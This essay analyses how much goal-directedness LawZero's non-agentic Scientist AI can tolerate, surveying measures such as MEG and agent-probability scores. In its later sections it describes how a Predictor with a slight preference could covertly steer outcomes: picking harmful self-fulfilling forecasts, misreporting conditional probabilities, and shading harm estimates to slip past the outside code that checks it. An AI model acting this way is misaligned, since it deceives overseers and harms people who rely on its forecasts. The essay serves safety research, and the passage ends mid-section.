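# How Much Goal-Directedness a Safety Argument for Non-Agentic AI Can Tolerate

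## From having no goals to having few enough

Non-agentic AI predicts, explains or answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. An agent, by contrast, observes its surroundings and acts to bring about some outcomes and avoid others. The large AI companies are mostly building agents, because software that plans and finishes a long task by itself is worth a lot of money. A smaller group of researchers wants to build non-agentic AI because they think the worst dangers of advanced AI come from combining high capability with goals that nobody intended.

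The safety argument for non-agentic AI is short if a system either has goals or has none. But many recent accounts of agency treat it as a matter of degree. On those accounts, "this system has no goals" can only mean that its goals are very few or very weak, so the argument depends on how few or how weak they must be for the system to be safe.

The Scientist AI is a leading proposal for non-agentic AI. LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, is still building it. The Canadian and German governments have since backed LawZero with C$300 million, according to BetaKit's September 2026 report *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

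### What the Scientist AI takes in and returns

The central component of the design is the Predictor, a neural network that assigns probabilities to statements. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the input is the sentence "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. In general, the Predictor takes a context x and a statement y, and estimates the probability that y is true given x. Large language models instead compute the probability of the next piece of text, so they can rate a false sentence as very likely because people often write it.

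The training data also differ from those of a language model. LawZero rewrites most raw text as a record of who said what, where and when, a step it calls contextualization. "Red is the best color" becomes the fact that a certain person wrote those words. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematics are still stated as plain facts. The Predictor then has to estimate whether a contested claim is true. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if the internet filled up with text saying that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would start to say so too, whereas a Predictor trained on contextualized data would only learn more about the people who say it.

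Training pushes the Predictor towards the honest posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follow from the data and a prior (a starting assignment of plausibility to theories). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, LawZero's formal safety paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (July 2026), gives the fullest account of this target. The paper uses "honest" in a narrow sense, to mean that an answer depends on the prior, the class of models and the data, and not on the answer's consequences. An honest answer can still be wrong, because the data may be thin or the prior bad.

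The Predictor works with two other parts. An Explainer proposes intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch, and the Predictor scores each one and averages over the results. Ordinary program code then decides what to release, with a guardrail that withholds any answer the Predictor rates as too risky to release. Some of the design exists only as a specification. The July paper lists requirements for contextualization, which much of the argument depends on, but offers no finished algorithm for it.

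### Why its designers expect safety from the absence of goals

An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls more resources, so self-preservation and the pursuit of power are useful subgoals for very different ends. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Scientist AI, argues that such subgoals are likely to emerge whatever goal the designers set, and that an agent with them could have reason to deceive people or resist shutdown. It also questions whether anyone can specify a goal precisely enough to prevent this. The case for non-agentic AI therefore begins with removing the goal, since a system without one would have no reason to pursue these subgoals.

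According to LawZero, current training methods can instil goals in two ways. People write with purposes, and a model that imitates their writing may pick up those purposes. Developers then reward the model for answers that human evaluators like, which favours answers for their effect on the evaluator. The July 2026 paper calls the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified.

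LawZero addresses imitation with contextualization and reward with consequence invariance, the property that training never favours a predictor because of what its deployed answers bring about. LawZero gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who has to forecast the tournament. He can ensure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. Doing so improves his score only if the forecast is scored against events he can influence. The Predictor's training score depends on a fixed dataset, and later events do not affect the same training run.

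The Predictor can still model agents and forecast the effects of its own answers. Predicting that a false rumour would cause a bank run is different from spreading the rumour to cause one, and the whole design depends on keeping the two separate.

This is a good argument about training pressure, but it gives reasons why goals should not arise and does not show that none are present. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Neither a randomly initialised network nor the ideal scientist towards which training moves it has coherent goals, so the difficulty is ensuring that the network does not acquire any on the way. Residual goal-directedness is whatever goal-directedness remains in a system designed to have none. LawZero allows for this possibility. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the July paper, describes a formal case that rests on assumptions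 and gives no absolute guarantee.

### Three pillars, each a matter of degree

The Scientist AI's designers divide agency into three "pillars" to explain what the system lacks. Bengio and colleagues set out these pillars in 2025, building on ideas of David Krueger and Max Tegmark, and Fornasiere and colleagues repeat them almost unchanged in their March 2026 overview.

Affordances are the actions available to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have almost no affordances.

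Intelligence, or capability, is how well a system can model the world, reason and plan, regardless of its preferences. A more intelligent system can make finer and better-aimed choices.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's outputs favour some outcomes in the world over others. The 2025 paper describes this as breaking a symmetry. Neither winning nor losing is preferred until someone chooses a goal, and a goal-directed agent prefers one of them, all else being equal.

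Three examples fix the idea. A chess engine counts as goal-directed, since its moves favour a win over a loss. A log-likelihood classifier does not. Such a classifier sorts cases into classes, and training scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the class that turned out to be correct. Suppose that a scan with certain features shows a tumour with probability p, and that the classifier reports q. Its average score is

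p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is highest when q = p. The best report is the true frequency, and the scoring rule has no favourite between tumour and no tumour.

The third example is a classifier that places twice as much weight on one class as on the other. This one, the authors write, does have a preference. A little algebra shows its size. With weight w on the tumour class the score becomes

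w p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q),

and the best report is now q = wp / (wp + 1 − p). For a true probability of 10% and a weight of 2, the classifier reports about 18%. The gap is a lean, a systematic departure from the honest estimate in the direction of a preferred outcome. Nothing ties w to the value 2, though. At w = 1.01 the report is 10.09%, a departure that hardly anyone would notice, and as w falls towards 1 the preference shrinks smoothly to nothing. The symmetry breaks at every value other than exactly 1. A yes-or-no definition would therefore put the classifier with w = 1.01 in the same class as the chess engine, which is hardly what a safety engineer wants to know about it.

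The chess engine also differs from the weighted classifier in that its moves bring about the win, whereas the classifier's reports of tumours do not cause tumours. The classifier's lean affects the world only through the people who read its reports and order more biopsies. The same would be true of a Predictor with a slight lean, since it outputs only numbers. How much harm those numbers can do depends on how others use them, and LawZero wants to use them to decide, among other things, which actions of other AI systems may go ahead.

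Researchers disagree even about what counts as having no goals. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung counts a system as minimally goal-directed when attributing goals to it helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. Bacteria meet this test, but a pocket calculator does not. Dung also holds that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. Both the 2025 paper and the March overview class a model that only fits the distribution of human text as not goal-directed. The disagreement is partly verbal, since a "goal" of accurate prediction need not favour any state of the world outside the text. But a Predictor could have no goals by LawZero's definition and one by Dung's, so a claim that a system has no goals is hard to interpret unless its author states the definition.

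Dung treats goal-directedness as one of five dimensions of agency, along with autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) builds profiles of AI systems from autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and notes that the field has no standard way to measure degrees of autonomy. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence as dimensions. The lists differ, but each allows a system to have more or less of a property that bears on its goals.

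### What a threshold claim has to supply

LawZero's claim has moved in the same direction. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, and that eliminating any one would be "sufficient to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk". They still constrained two, goal-directedness and affordances, for redundancy. Agency "is not binary but comes in degrees", they argued, so a safety case should not depend on a single barrier. By March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues had adopted the weaker premise that removing any one pillar "substantially reduces the associated risks". They call a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three. Their abstract still describes a system incapable of holding goals, but in the body of the paper they aim for "a marked lack of goal-directedness".

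The change matters because the argument from removal is strongest when goal-directedness is zero. If danger were the product of the three pillars, zero goal-directedness would make it zero however capable the system became, but if goal-directedness were only cut to one hundredth of its former value, a hundredfold increase in capability would cancel the reduction. Nobody has shown that danger is such a product, and the true relation may be more or less favorable. But LawZero intends to push capability as far as possible, so it cannot rely on low capability to offset any remaining goal-directedness.

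"The system has no goals" has thus become a threshold claim, which says that a system's goal-directedness is below a level at which it would be dangerous. To support such a claim, a developer needs a measure that ranks systems by goal-directedness instead of only sorting them into agents and non-agents, and a stated threshold on that measure that a system could in principle exceed. The developer also needs evidence that this particular system stays below the threshold, both in the laboratory and in use, and a reason to think that staying below it keeps harm low.

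Drink-driving law has all four: a unit (grams of alcohol per litre of blood), a limit (0.5 in most of the European Union), a breath test, and crash statistics that show how risk rises with blood alcohol. Many countries set a lower limit for novices and lorry drivers because the same alcohol level is more dangerous when they are driving.

For a similar reason, a threshold claim about AI has to specify the conditions under which it holds. The 2025 paper observes that a language model with no goal-directedness as a predictor can still serve a goal if surrounding code writes that goal into its input at every step. Measuring the model alone would therefore reveal little about how the combined system behaves. The claim must also specify which component it covers. By LawZero's minimal definition, a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in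 some way. The Predictor is supposed not to care, but the complete Scientist AI does, since its guardrail withholds answers because of what they might cause. LawZero accepts this and argues that a preference written in code that people can inspect is safer than one hidden in a network's weights.

The conditions should also include capability, because a measurement of goal-directedness in a small Predictor would have to hold for a much larger one. It is unclear whether the larger one would be more or less goal-directed. Bengio and colleagues expected in 2025 that more computing power would make the Scientist AI safer, because training has a single best solution and more computation brings the network closer to it. They expected the reverse for agents, with both the likelihood and the severity of losing control rising with capability. A Predictor with some residual goal-directedness partly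 fits both cases.

LawZero has supplied part of what a threshold claim needs. The symmetry definition specifies what to measure but gives no scale. Contextualization and consequence invariance are grounds for expecting a low value, and the pillars give an informal reason why a low value should help. But the March overview gives no threshold value, since it does not define how marked a "marked lack" has to be. In the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues set an explicit threshold for the harm that a deployed Predictor would cause, but not for its goal-directedness.

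## How degrees of goal-directedness are defined and computed

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, like Dung, based the attribution of goals on whether they help predict behaviour. Because a goal can help a little or a lot, this idea can be used to measure how goal-directed a system is, as well as whether it is goal-directed at all. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The score is how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system optimises a given utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome.

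### Scoring a mouse

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with a piece of cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can see where the cheese is and moves left or right. It moves towards the cheese and gets it 80% of the time, and otherwise gets nothing.

The calculation begins with a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which. The variables here are the position of the cheese, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The modeller chooses the move as the decision variable and getting the cheese as the target variable, then picks a utility function over the target, here +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

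The next step is to model how something with this utility function would behave. A goal-directed system can be unskilled, so the model has to cover every level of skill. The mouse's average utility can range from −1, if it always runs away from the cheese, to +1, if it always runs towards it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For each attainable average, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. A mouse that tosses a coin to choose its direction gets an average of 0, and so does a mouse that always turns left. The model includes only the coin-tossing policy, because a liking for cheese does not explain why a mouse would always turn left.

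For a single decision under these policies, the probability of a move is proportional to exp(βu), where u is the move's expected utility and β is a "rationality parameter". A mouse with a β of 0 chooses uniformly at random, one with a large positive β almost always gets the cheese, and one with a negative β avoids it.

The modeller then finds the policy in the set that best predicts the real mouse. The standard of prediction is the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the move the mouse made. The best predictor here has β = ln 2, which sends it towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average is

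0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A uniform guess between left and right would have an average log probability of ln 0.5 = −0.69. Subtracting this from the first figure gives the MEG score, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. The score is measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms, and one fair coin flip carries 0.69 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average log probability is 0 and its MEG score is 0.69.

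With more than one decision, the formula adds up the same difference over all of them:

MEG(π, U) = max over m of E_π [ Σ ( ln m(d | x) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the observed policy, U is the utility function, and m ranges over the most random policies for U. The sum runs over the decisions, and at each one the system sees x and picks d from n options. E_π is the average over what the observed policy does.

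MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as how much evidence behaviour provides for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Three nats of evidence shift even odds to about 20 to 1. An observer gets that much, on average, from five moves by the mouse that never misses, or from 16 moves by the mouse that is right 80% of the time. A mouse that goes to the cheese 51% of the time scores only 0.0002 nats per move, so the observer would need about 15,000 moves. Near zero, the score grows with the square of the preference, so a preference one-tenth as strong provides about a hundredth as much evidence per move. Detecting residual goal-directedness therefore takes far more data than the strength of the preference suggests.

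### Properties of the score

MEG does not change if the modeller multiplies the utility function by a number or adds a constant to it, which is desirable because the units of utility are arbitrary. An older technique for inferring goals from behaviour lacks this property. If the modeller plugs in a utility function directly, doubling its values moves the predictive accuracy for the cheese-seeking mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, although the mouse's behaviour is the same. In MEG, β halves when the utility doubles, so the prediction stays the same. The multiplier may also be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. For those who find this odd, MacDermott and colleagues suggest attaching a minus sign to the score of any policy that does worse than random. But because MEG ignores the scale of utility, it does not measure how much is at stake, which limits its use for predicting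 harm.

The lowest possible score is 0, which a uniformly random policy always gets. The highest is the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal policy. The maximum is 0.69 nats for one choice between two options and 6.9 nats for ten such choices. A mouse that is right 80% of the time scores 1.9 nats over ten of these choices, more than a perfect mouse can score on one. A cut-off in nats is therefore meaningless without the number of decisions and options.

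MEG is also zero for any utility function that the decisions cannot affect. A forecast of an eclipse has no influence on the eclipse, so under this measure a forecaster cannot be goal-directed towards the eclipse, however accurate the forecast is. The result for a system like the Predictor therefore depends on which arrows the causal model includes. If the modeller leaves out the arrow from a forecast to the people who act on it, MEG will be zero for every goal concerning those people, however the system behaves.

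### When nobody knows the goal

A developer who worries about hidden goals does not know which utility function to test, so MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. The mouse example has effectively three, since the mouse can prefer cheese, prefer no cheese, or be indifferent. In larger problems, a neural network can represent the class, and an algorithm adjusts the network and β until the resulting policy predicts the behaviour as well as possible.

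This search can get stuck at a suboptimal solution, so it only yields a lower bound on the true score. That is a serious drawback for a claim that goal-directedness is below some threshold, which needs an upper bound. A low result may only mean that the search failed to find the right utility function.

According to one theorem, if a system's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer set of variables, then its MEG towards the nearer variables, with the utility function unknown, is at least as high as its MEG towards the distant outcome. For example, a system that is goal-directed towards the state of the world next week must also appear goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow. A tester would therefore not have to follow the consequences of an answer for years, provided that the nearer variables capture every route to the later outcome.

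MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of the score in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row, and wind sometimes pushes the agent upwards. The agent gets +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

In one experiment, policies acted at random at rates from 0.1 to 0.9. The score with respect to the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 nats at a rate of 0.1 to 0.95 at 0.3 and 0.04 at 0.6, and stayed below 0.01 after that. With the utility function unknown, the score fell from 26.1 to 11.0 to 1.0 at the same rates, and then to about 0.1. Both versions rank the policies sensibly until the scores are close to zero. But the scores differ by a factor of ten, so a policy with 10% random actions could look weakly or strongly goal-directed depending on which one a tester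 reports.

The other experiment used only optimal policies and made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four. The known-utility score fell from 37.8 nats to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising to 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues explain the overall decrease by saying that doing well on a task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation when many policies do well on it. The unknown-utility score stayed between 32.1 and 35.4 nats, because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the known one does.

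In the one-square case, the search over utility functions also fell short, averaging 34.3 when the known reward scored 37.8. The maximum over a class is at least as high as the score of any member. The network should be able to represent the known reward in so small a world, and if it can, the search underestimated the maximum by at least 3.5 nats on average.

CliffWorld is tiny, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may be intractable in high-dimensional settings. It also requires running different policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough. A deeper limitation is that the score depends on which variables are chosen. Given a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it outputs would reveal little. If a system's behaviour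 is directed at a variable that nobody included, its score may be misleadingly low. Scores also depend on the situations in which the system acts. Two policies that differ only in their first move can end up in different parts of the environment and get very different scores, so a low score in the laboratory does not guarantee a low score in use.

### The probability of being an agent

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) also starts from Dennett, but it computes the probability that a system is an agent. An observer describes a device by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. A falling stone is easier to predict with Newton's laws than with a desire to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that picks moves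 in the Go program AlphaGo can play well just by reacting to the board, without search, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than its list of weights.

The calculation compares two averages. M_d is the probability of the observed actions averaged over many possible device rules, and M_g is the same probability averaged over many possible goals and rates of error. With even odds beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

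P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves through a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. The probability that the triangle was an agent was close to zero when it ran in circles for 25 steps, and 0.08 when it took 100 random steps. The probability was above 0.99 when it went straight to a balloon, and also when it took 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36. The evidence for an agent was stronger on this wandering route (11.5 nats) than on the direct route to a nearer balloon (6.9 nats), because the difficulty of reaching the farther balloon outweighed the detours.

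The same formulas apply to the mouse. Suppose a device can have one probability of turning left when the cheese is on the left and another when it is on the right, while an agent wants the cheese and has a single error rate. The cheese appears equally often on each side, and each mouse's turn counts match its long-run average as closely as whole numbers allow.

| Mouse | MEG per choice, in nats | Probability of being an agent after 10 choices | Probability of being an agent after 100 choices |
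|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

A cut-off at a probability of 0.82 would clear the perfect mouse after ten choices and flag the 80% mouse after a hundred. A cut-off at 0.5 nats per choice would do the reverse. The probability measures how sure an observer is, and it grows the longer the observer watches, even if the behaviour never changes.

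The coin-tossing mouse has a MEG of exactly zero, yet after 100 choices its probability of being an agent is 0.80. Both hypotheses fit its behaviour equally well, but the agent hypothesis has one adjustable number and the device hypothesis has two, so Bayes' rule favours the agent hypothesis as the simpler one. In the balloon grid, with a different set of devices and goals, random behaviour was judged more likely to come from a device. The result therefore depends on which hypotheses the observer compares. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this and call the probability subjective. They also note that nearly everything may look like an agent under one otherwise attractive prior, which penalises slow computation, and they propose a heavier penalty on complex goals to compensate. Changing that penalty would move every score relative to a fixed cut-off.

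### Counting the goals that a policy would serve

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted something easier to compute. They imagine two ways of producing a policy. One is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a reward function at random (their word for a utility function that pays out step by step) and then take a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. Their score is the ratio

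G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

The score runs from 0 to infinity, and a neutral policy scores 1. A high score means the policy is optimal for an unusually large share of reward functions. In a variant, the random reward function gives rewards in only a few states, which should favour policies that look far ahead.

A mouse that never acts at random has four possible policies: go to the cheese, avoid it, always turn left, and always turn right. Picking one at random gives each a probability of 1/4. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese. Half of all reward functions then make going to the cheese optimal and half make avoiding it optimal, so each of these two policies scores 2 and always turning left scores 0. Now suppose the reward function may treat cheese on the left and cheese on the right as different outcomes. Each of the four policies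 is then optimal for a quarter of the reward functions and scores 1, so the cheese-seeking mouse's score falls from 2 to 1 even though its behavior is the same.

Nobody can list all the reward functions in larger worlds, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell which of the two methods produced a policy. If the classifier gives probability p to the random-reward method, the policy's score is p/(1 − p). They tested this on 10,000 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The best single predictor was whether a policy stayed in one state forever. High-scoring policies tended to avoid this and to pass through states from which they could reach many others, a pattern earlier work had linked to seeking power.

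A harder test used a simulated taxi. As hoped, the classifiers gave high scores to policies trained to deliver passengers, but they gave even higher scores to policies that the researchers had randomly altered so that the taxi stood still less often. Xu and Rivera call this result surprising and the taxi tests inconclusive. The classifiers may have learned to detect movement more than goals. Xu and Rivera also applied a looser version of the method to a language model.

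The ratio and MEG can differ on the systems that a safety engineer would most want to find. A policy that is optimal for one unusual reward function and almost no other has a ratio near 0, but its MEG with respect to that function can be as high as possible. A developer who used the ratio to screen for hidden goals could therefore pass a system that pursues a single unusual goal.

Vanessa Kosoy's definition, which Xu and Rivera discuss, instead compares the length of the shortest program that matches the system's performance with the length of a description of the system's goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the share of actions that are optimal and the distance from the optimal policy. A researcher could compute several of these scores in one environment and build a conversion table, but it would fail in another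 environment because the scores use different baselines. MEG compares behaviour with random behaviour, the agent probability compares it with simple reflexes, and the ratio depends on how many goals a policy would serve.

### Whether the degree exists apart from an observer

All these measures require someone to make choices. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes the fit between a system and an observer's framework for modeling it, and several frameworks may predict equally well.

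Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples have straightforward answers. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every policy is trivially optimal and a random walk is indistinguishable from a search for cheese. They infer that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But the MEG in this case is 0, the lowest possible score. They reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest possible score here, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but it is a problem only if someone takes the 0 as proof that the mouse does not want cheese. In another counterexample, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They doubt whether the theorem about causal influence covers this case, but the formula gives 0 without the theorem. Every policy has the same expected utility, so the uniform policy is the only maximum entropy policy.

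Their point about granularity is harder to dismiss. It is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and whether it would still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. For MEG, the theorem about nearer and more distant variables gives a partial answer. If a coarse target such as "any cheese" depends only on a finer one such as "which cheese", the unknown-utility score for the finer target is at least as high as for the coarse one. A tester could therefore cover every coarser goal by measuring at the finest level. But a very fine description of the world also records the system's own actions, and with those as targets every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. The tester therefore has to judge how fine the description should be.

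Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that race for the same cheese and react to each other. Their causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG does not allow, and the game-theoretic methods that handle such loops quickly require too much computation. A modeller can avoid the loop by scoring one mouse and treating the other as a fixed part of the environment, but the score then holds only while the other mouse behaves as assumed. This limits its use for AI systems that interact with people and with one another.

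Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not remove the problem, because different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal. As evidence, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained separate classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goal-directedness, because the small networks had no goals in any interesting sense and, as Rajcic and Søgaard grant, the failure might be due to the type of classifier used to read the weights.

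A defender can reply that a relative score is still useful. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes this reply briefly, saying that the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. Speed is relative too, and speed limits work because everyone measures speed against the road. Similarly, two engineers who agree on the variables, the environment and the utility function will calculate the same MEG. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to accepting this. They do not consider the measures fundamentally misguided, and mainly ask researchers to state their assumptions and apply the methods only where those assumptions hold. They would still rather observe systems in realistic simulations, which avoids having to define goals.

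The objection is therefore less a problem for measuring goal-directedness than for threshold claims that don't specify the variables and environment. "The goal-directedness of this system is 0.1" has no definite meaning unless it is restated as something like "its MEG towards these variables, in this environment, is 0.1 nats per decision." The restated claim is much narrower, and nobody has yet agreed on which variables it should use.

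### The search for a better definition

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) is a September 2026 survey inviting mathematicians into the field. Levine writes that agency comes in degrees, from a thermostat through a chess engine to a human being, and asks what exactly increases along this scale. He does not propose a measure. "Pending a definition", he uses the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete about half the time, which is closer to a measure of capability than of goal-directedness.

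The survey describes a goal mathematically in two ways, either as a utility function over what happens or as a probability distribution g over the observations that the agent would like to receive and acts to bring about. The two descriptions are closely related because the logarithm of g can serve as a utility function. Neither specifies how strongly a system must pursue a goal to count as having one.

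Levine also describes a test that could become part of a better definition. If someone connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will turn on the air conditioner whenever the room is too cold, making the room colder. It pursues its set temperature only as long as the surrounding mechanisms stay the same. If a system kept reaching the same result after many such rewirings, that would be much stronger evidence that it was pursuing that result. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggested in 2024 that tests under intervention might separate true goals from those that merely fit the behaviour in one setting. Counting the rewirings after which a system still reaches the same result would give a scale, but one that mixes goal-directedness with capability, because coping with a rewiring takes a good model of the world.

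According to the survey, no behavioural measure can recover both a system's goal and its model of the world without further assumptions, because the same behaviour fits many pairings of the two. If an observer already knows the system's utility function, and the system does well enough under many different interventions, the observer can work out its model of the relevant causes from its choices. MEG avoids the problem by using the modeller's causal model, which in effect assumes that the system is right about how the world works. Levine mentions a delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. A MEG calculation based on the correct map would wrongly indicate that the drone strongly prefers to leave pizzas on highways.

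## Where a safe threshold could be placed

Scores like MEG rank systems by goal-directedness, but nobody has identified the score above which a system becomes dangerous. A developer could set the threshold at zero, at the point where a system starts to benefit from departing from accuracy, or at the point where goals explain its behaviour better than mechanisms do. The threshold could also be much higher, where a system's goals become large-scale and long-term.

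### Zero, and forecasts that make themselves true

The best case for zero comes from situations in which acting on a preference costs nothing. Suppose that depositors read a system's forecasts about their bank. If the system forecasts a 10% chance of failure, most of them stay and the chance is 10%. If it forecasts 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. Both forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that each is still correct after people have reacted to it. They also earn the same average log score,

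0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9 = −0.33,

because one outcome has a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9 in both cases. Accuracy gives no reason to choose either forecast, so the slightest preference about the bank's future decides. A system with a millionth of another's preference for failure would release the same 90% forecast and do the same damage.

The two scores would differ if the higher self-consistent forecast were 80%, whose average score is −0.50. A system scored on later events would then favour 10%, because that forecast makes the future easier to predict. The Scientist AI's training does not score deployed forecasts on later events, so it does not favour either number, or settle the choice in any other case where more than one forecast is self-consistent.

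Bengio and colleagues describe a case with far more room for choice. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of a rise equals the forecast as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. If the system always forecasts 1/2, the number neither rises nor falls on average. If the system prefers high numbers and always forecasts 3/4, its forecasts are still correct, but the number rises by an average of half a unit per step, or about 100 units in 200 steps.

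Consequence invariance would prevent the predictor in the example from steering the number to 7 from every starting point. Up and down are mirror images in the example, and a predictor with this property has to treat them alike. If it forecasts a 3/4 chance of a rise when the number is at −5, it must forecast a 1/4 chance of a rise when the number is at 5. Any tendency to steer towards 7 from one position would therefore be matched by an equal tendency to steer towards −7 from the mirrored position. The predictor could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the system's query language can express, which they do not analyse.

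### Letting outside code choose

LawZero's main reply to the problem of ties is that the Predictor does not have to break them. The Predictor answers conditional questions, such as how likely the bank is to fail if the system releases a forecast of 10%. Each question has one honest answer, which is 10% for a release of 10% and 90% for a release of 90%. Ordinary code then looks for a forecast that would be accurate if released. If it finds several, it chooses by what Bengio and colleagues call "explicit, audited criteria", and if it finds none, it can take the forecast that comes closest. The criteria they allow include calibration on fixed data, fixed test suites and a lower predicted probability of harm. If the designers count a bank failure as harm, the code can release the 10% forecast because it makes failure less likely.

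In a footnote to LawZero's March overview, Fornasiere and colleagues propose a different rule, which chooses a forecast without regard to consequences, for example by taking the one that commits the least about the future. If commitment means confidence, this rule cannot choose between 10% and 90%, which are equally confident. And if a forecast of 50% were also self-consistent, the code would have to release it, giving the bank even odds of failure when 10% was available. The harm-based rule handles the bank better, but it builds a preference about the outcome into the system. The complete system's goal-directedness is then above zero, and only the Predictor's could still be zero.

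The reply also depends on the Predictor's own answers. Suppose the code tries forecasts of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and keeps those that match the Predictor's conditional answer to within one percentage point. An honest Predictor leaves 10% and 90% on the list. A Predictor that favours the bank's failure could answer 12% to the question about a 10% release, which would leave 90% as the only candidate. That false answer lowers its expected score by 0.002 nats on one question. The outside code helps somewhat by increasing the score the Predictor loses when it acts on its preference, but the loss is still small for a change of 80 percentage points in the bank's chance of failing.

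Comparing harms can also produce ties. If two forecasts each carry a 3% risk of the specified harm, a Predictor can determine which is chosen by reporting 2.99% for one of them, which raises its expected loss by less than a millionth of a nat. The designers could have the code ignore differences this small and apply a fixed rule instead, but small changes in the reported risks could still determine the choice for pairs near the cut-off. The two forecasts may also differ greatly in ways that the designers' definition of harm leaves out.

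Sequences of forecasts are even harder to handle because the consistency condition covers one query at a time. Each forecast of 3/4 in the wandering-number example satisfies the condition, so code that checks every release separately could approve all 200. Bengio and colleagues recognise that many acceptable releases might add up to a larger effect, but they leave the relation between a single release and the whole sequence to be worked out for each deployment. Fornasiere and colleagues also say that getting accurate answers to the conditional questions is still an open problem.

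Ties are therefore a strong reason to keep the Predictor's preferences as close to zero as possible and to take choices between self-consistent forecasts away from it. They are a weaker reason to make zero the pass mark, because no trained network would pass. Bengio and colleagues expect that a network will almost certainly violate consequence invariance at the start of training, since its errors favour some outcomes by accident. They think it is too much to hope that the network will satisfy the property throughout training, so they require it of the training process instead. An accidental error is different from a preference, but a threshold of exactly zero rules out both. Nobody could confirm a pass anyway, because the evidence from each observation shrinks with the square of the preference's size.

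### When a departure from accuracy pays

Away from ties, a system that acts on a preference gives up some accuracy, and a weak preference may not be worth the loss. The goal weight, written λ, is how much accuracy a system would give up for one unit of a preferred outcome. A departure from the honest answer pays when

λ × outcome gained > accuracy lost.

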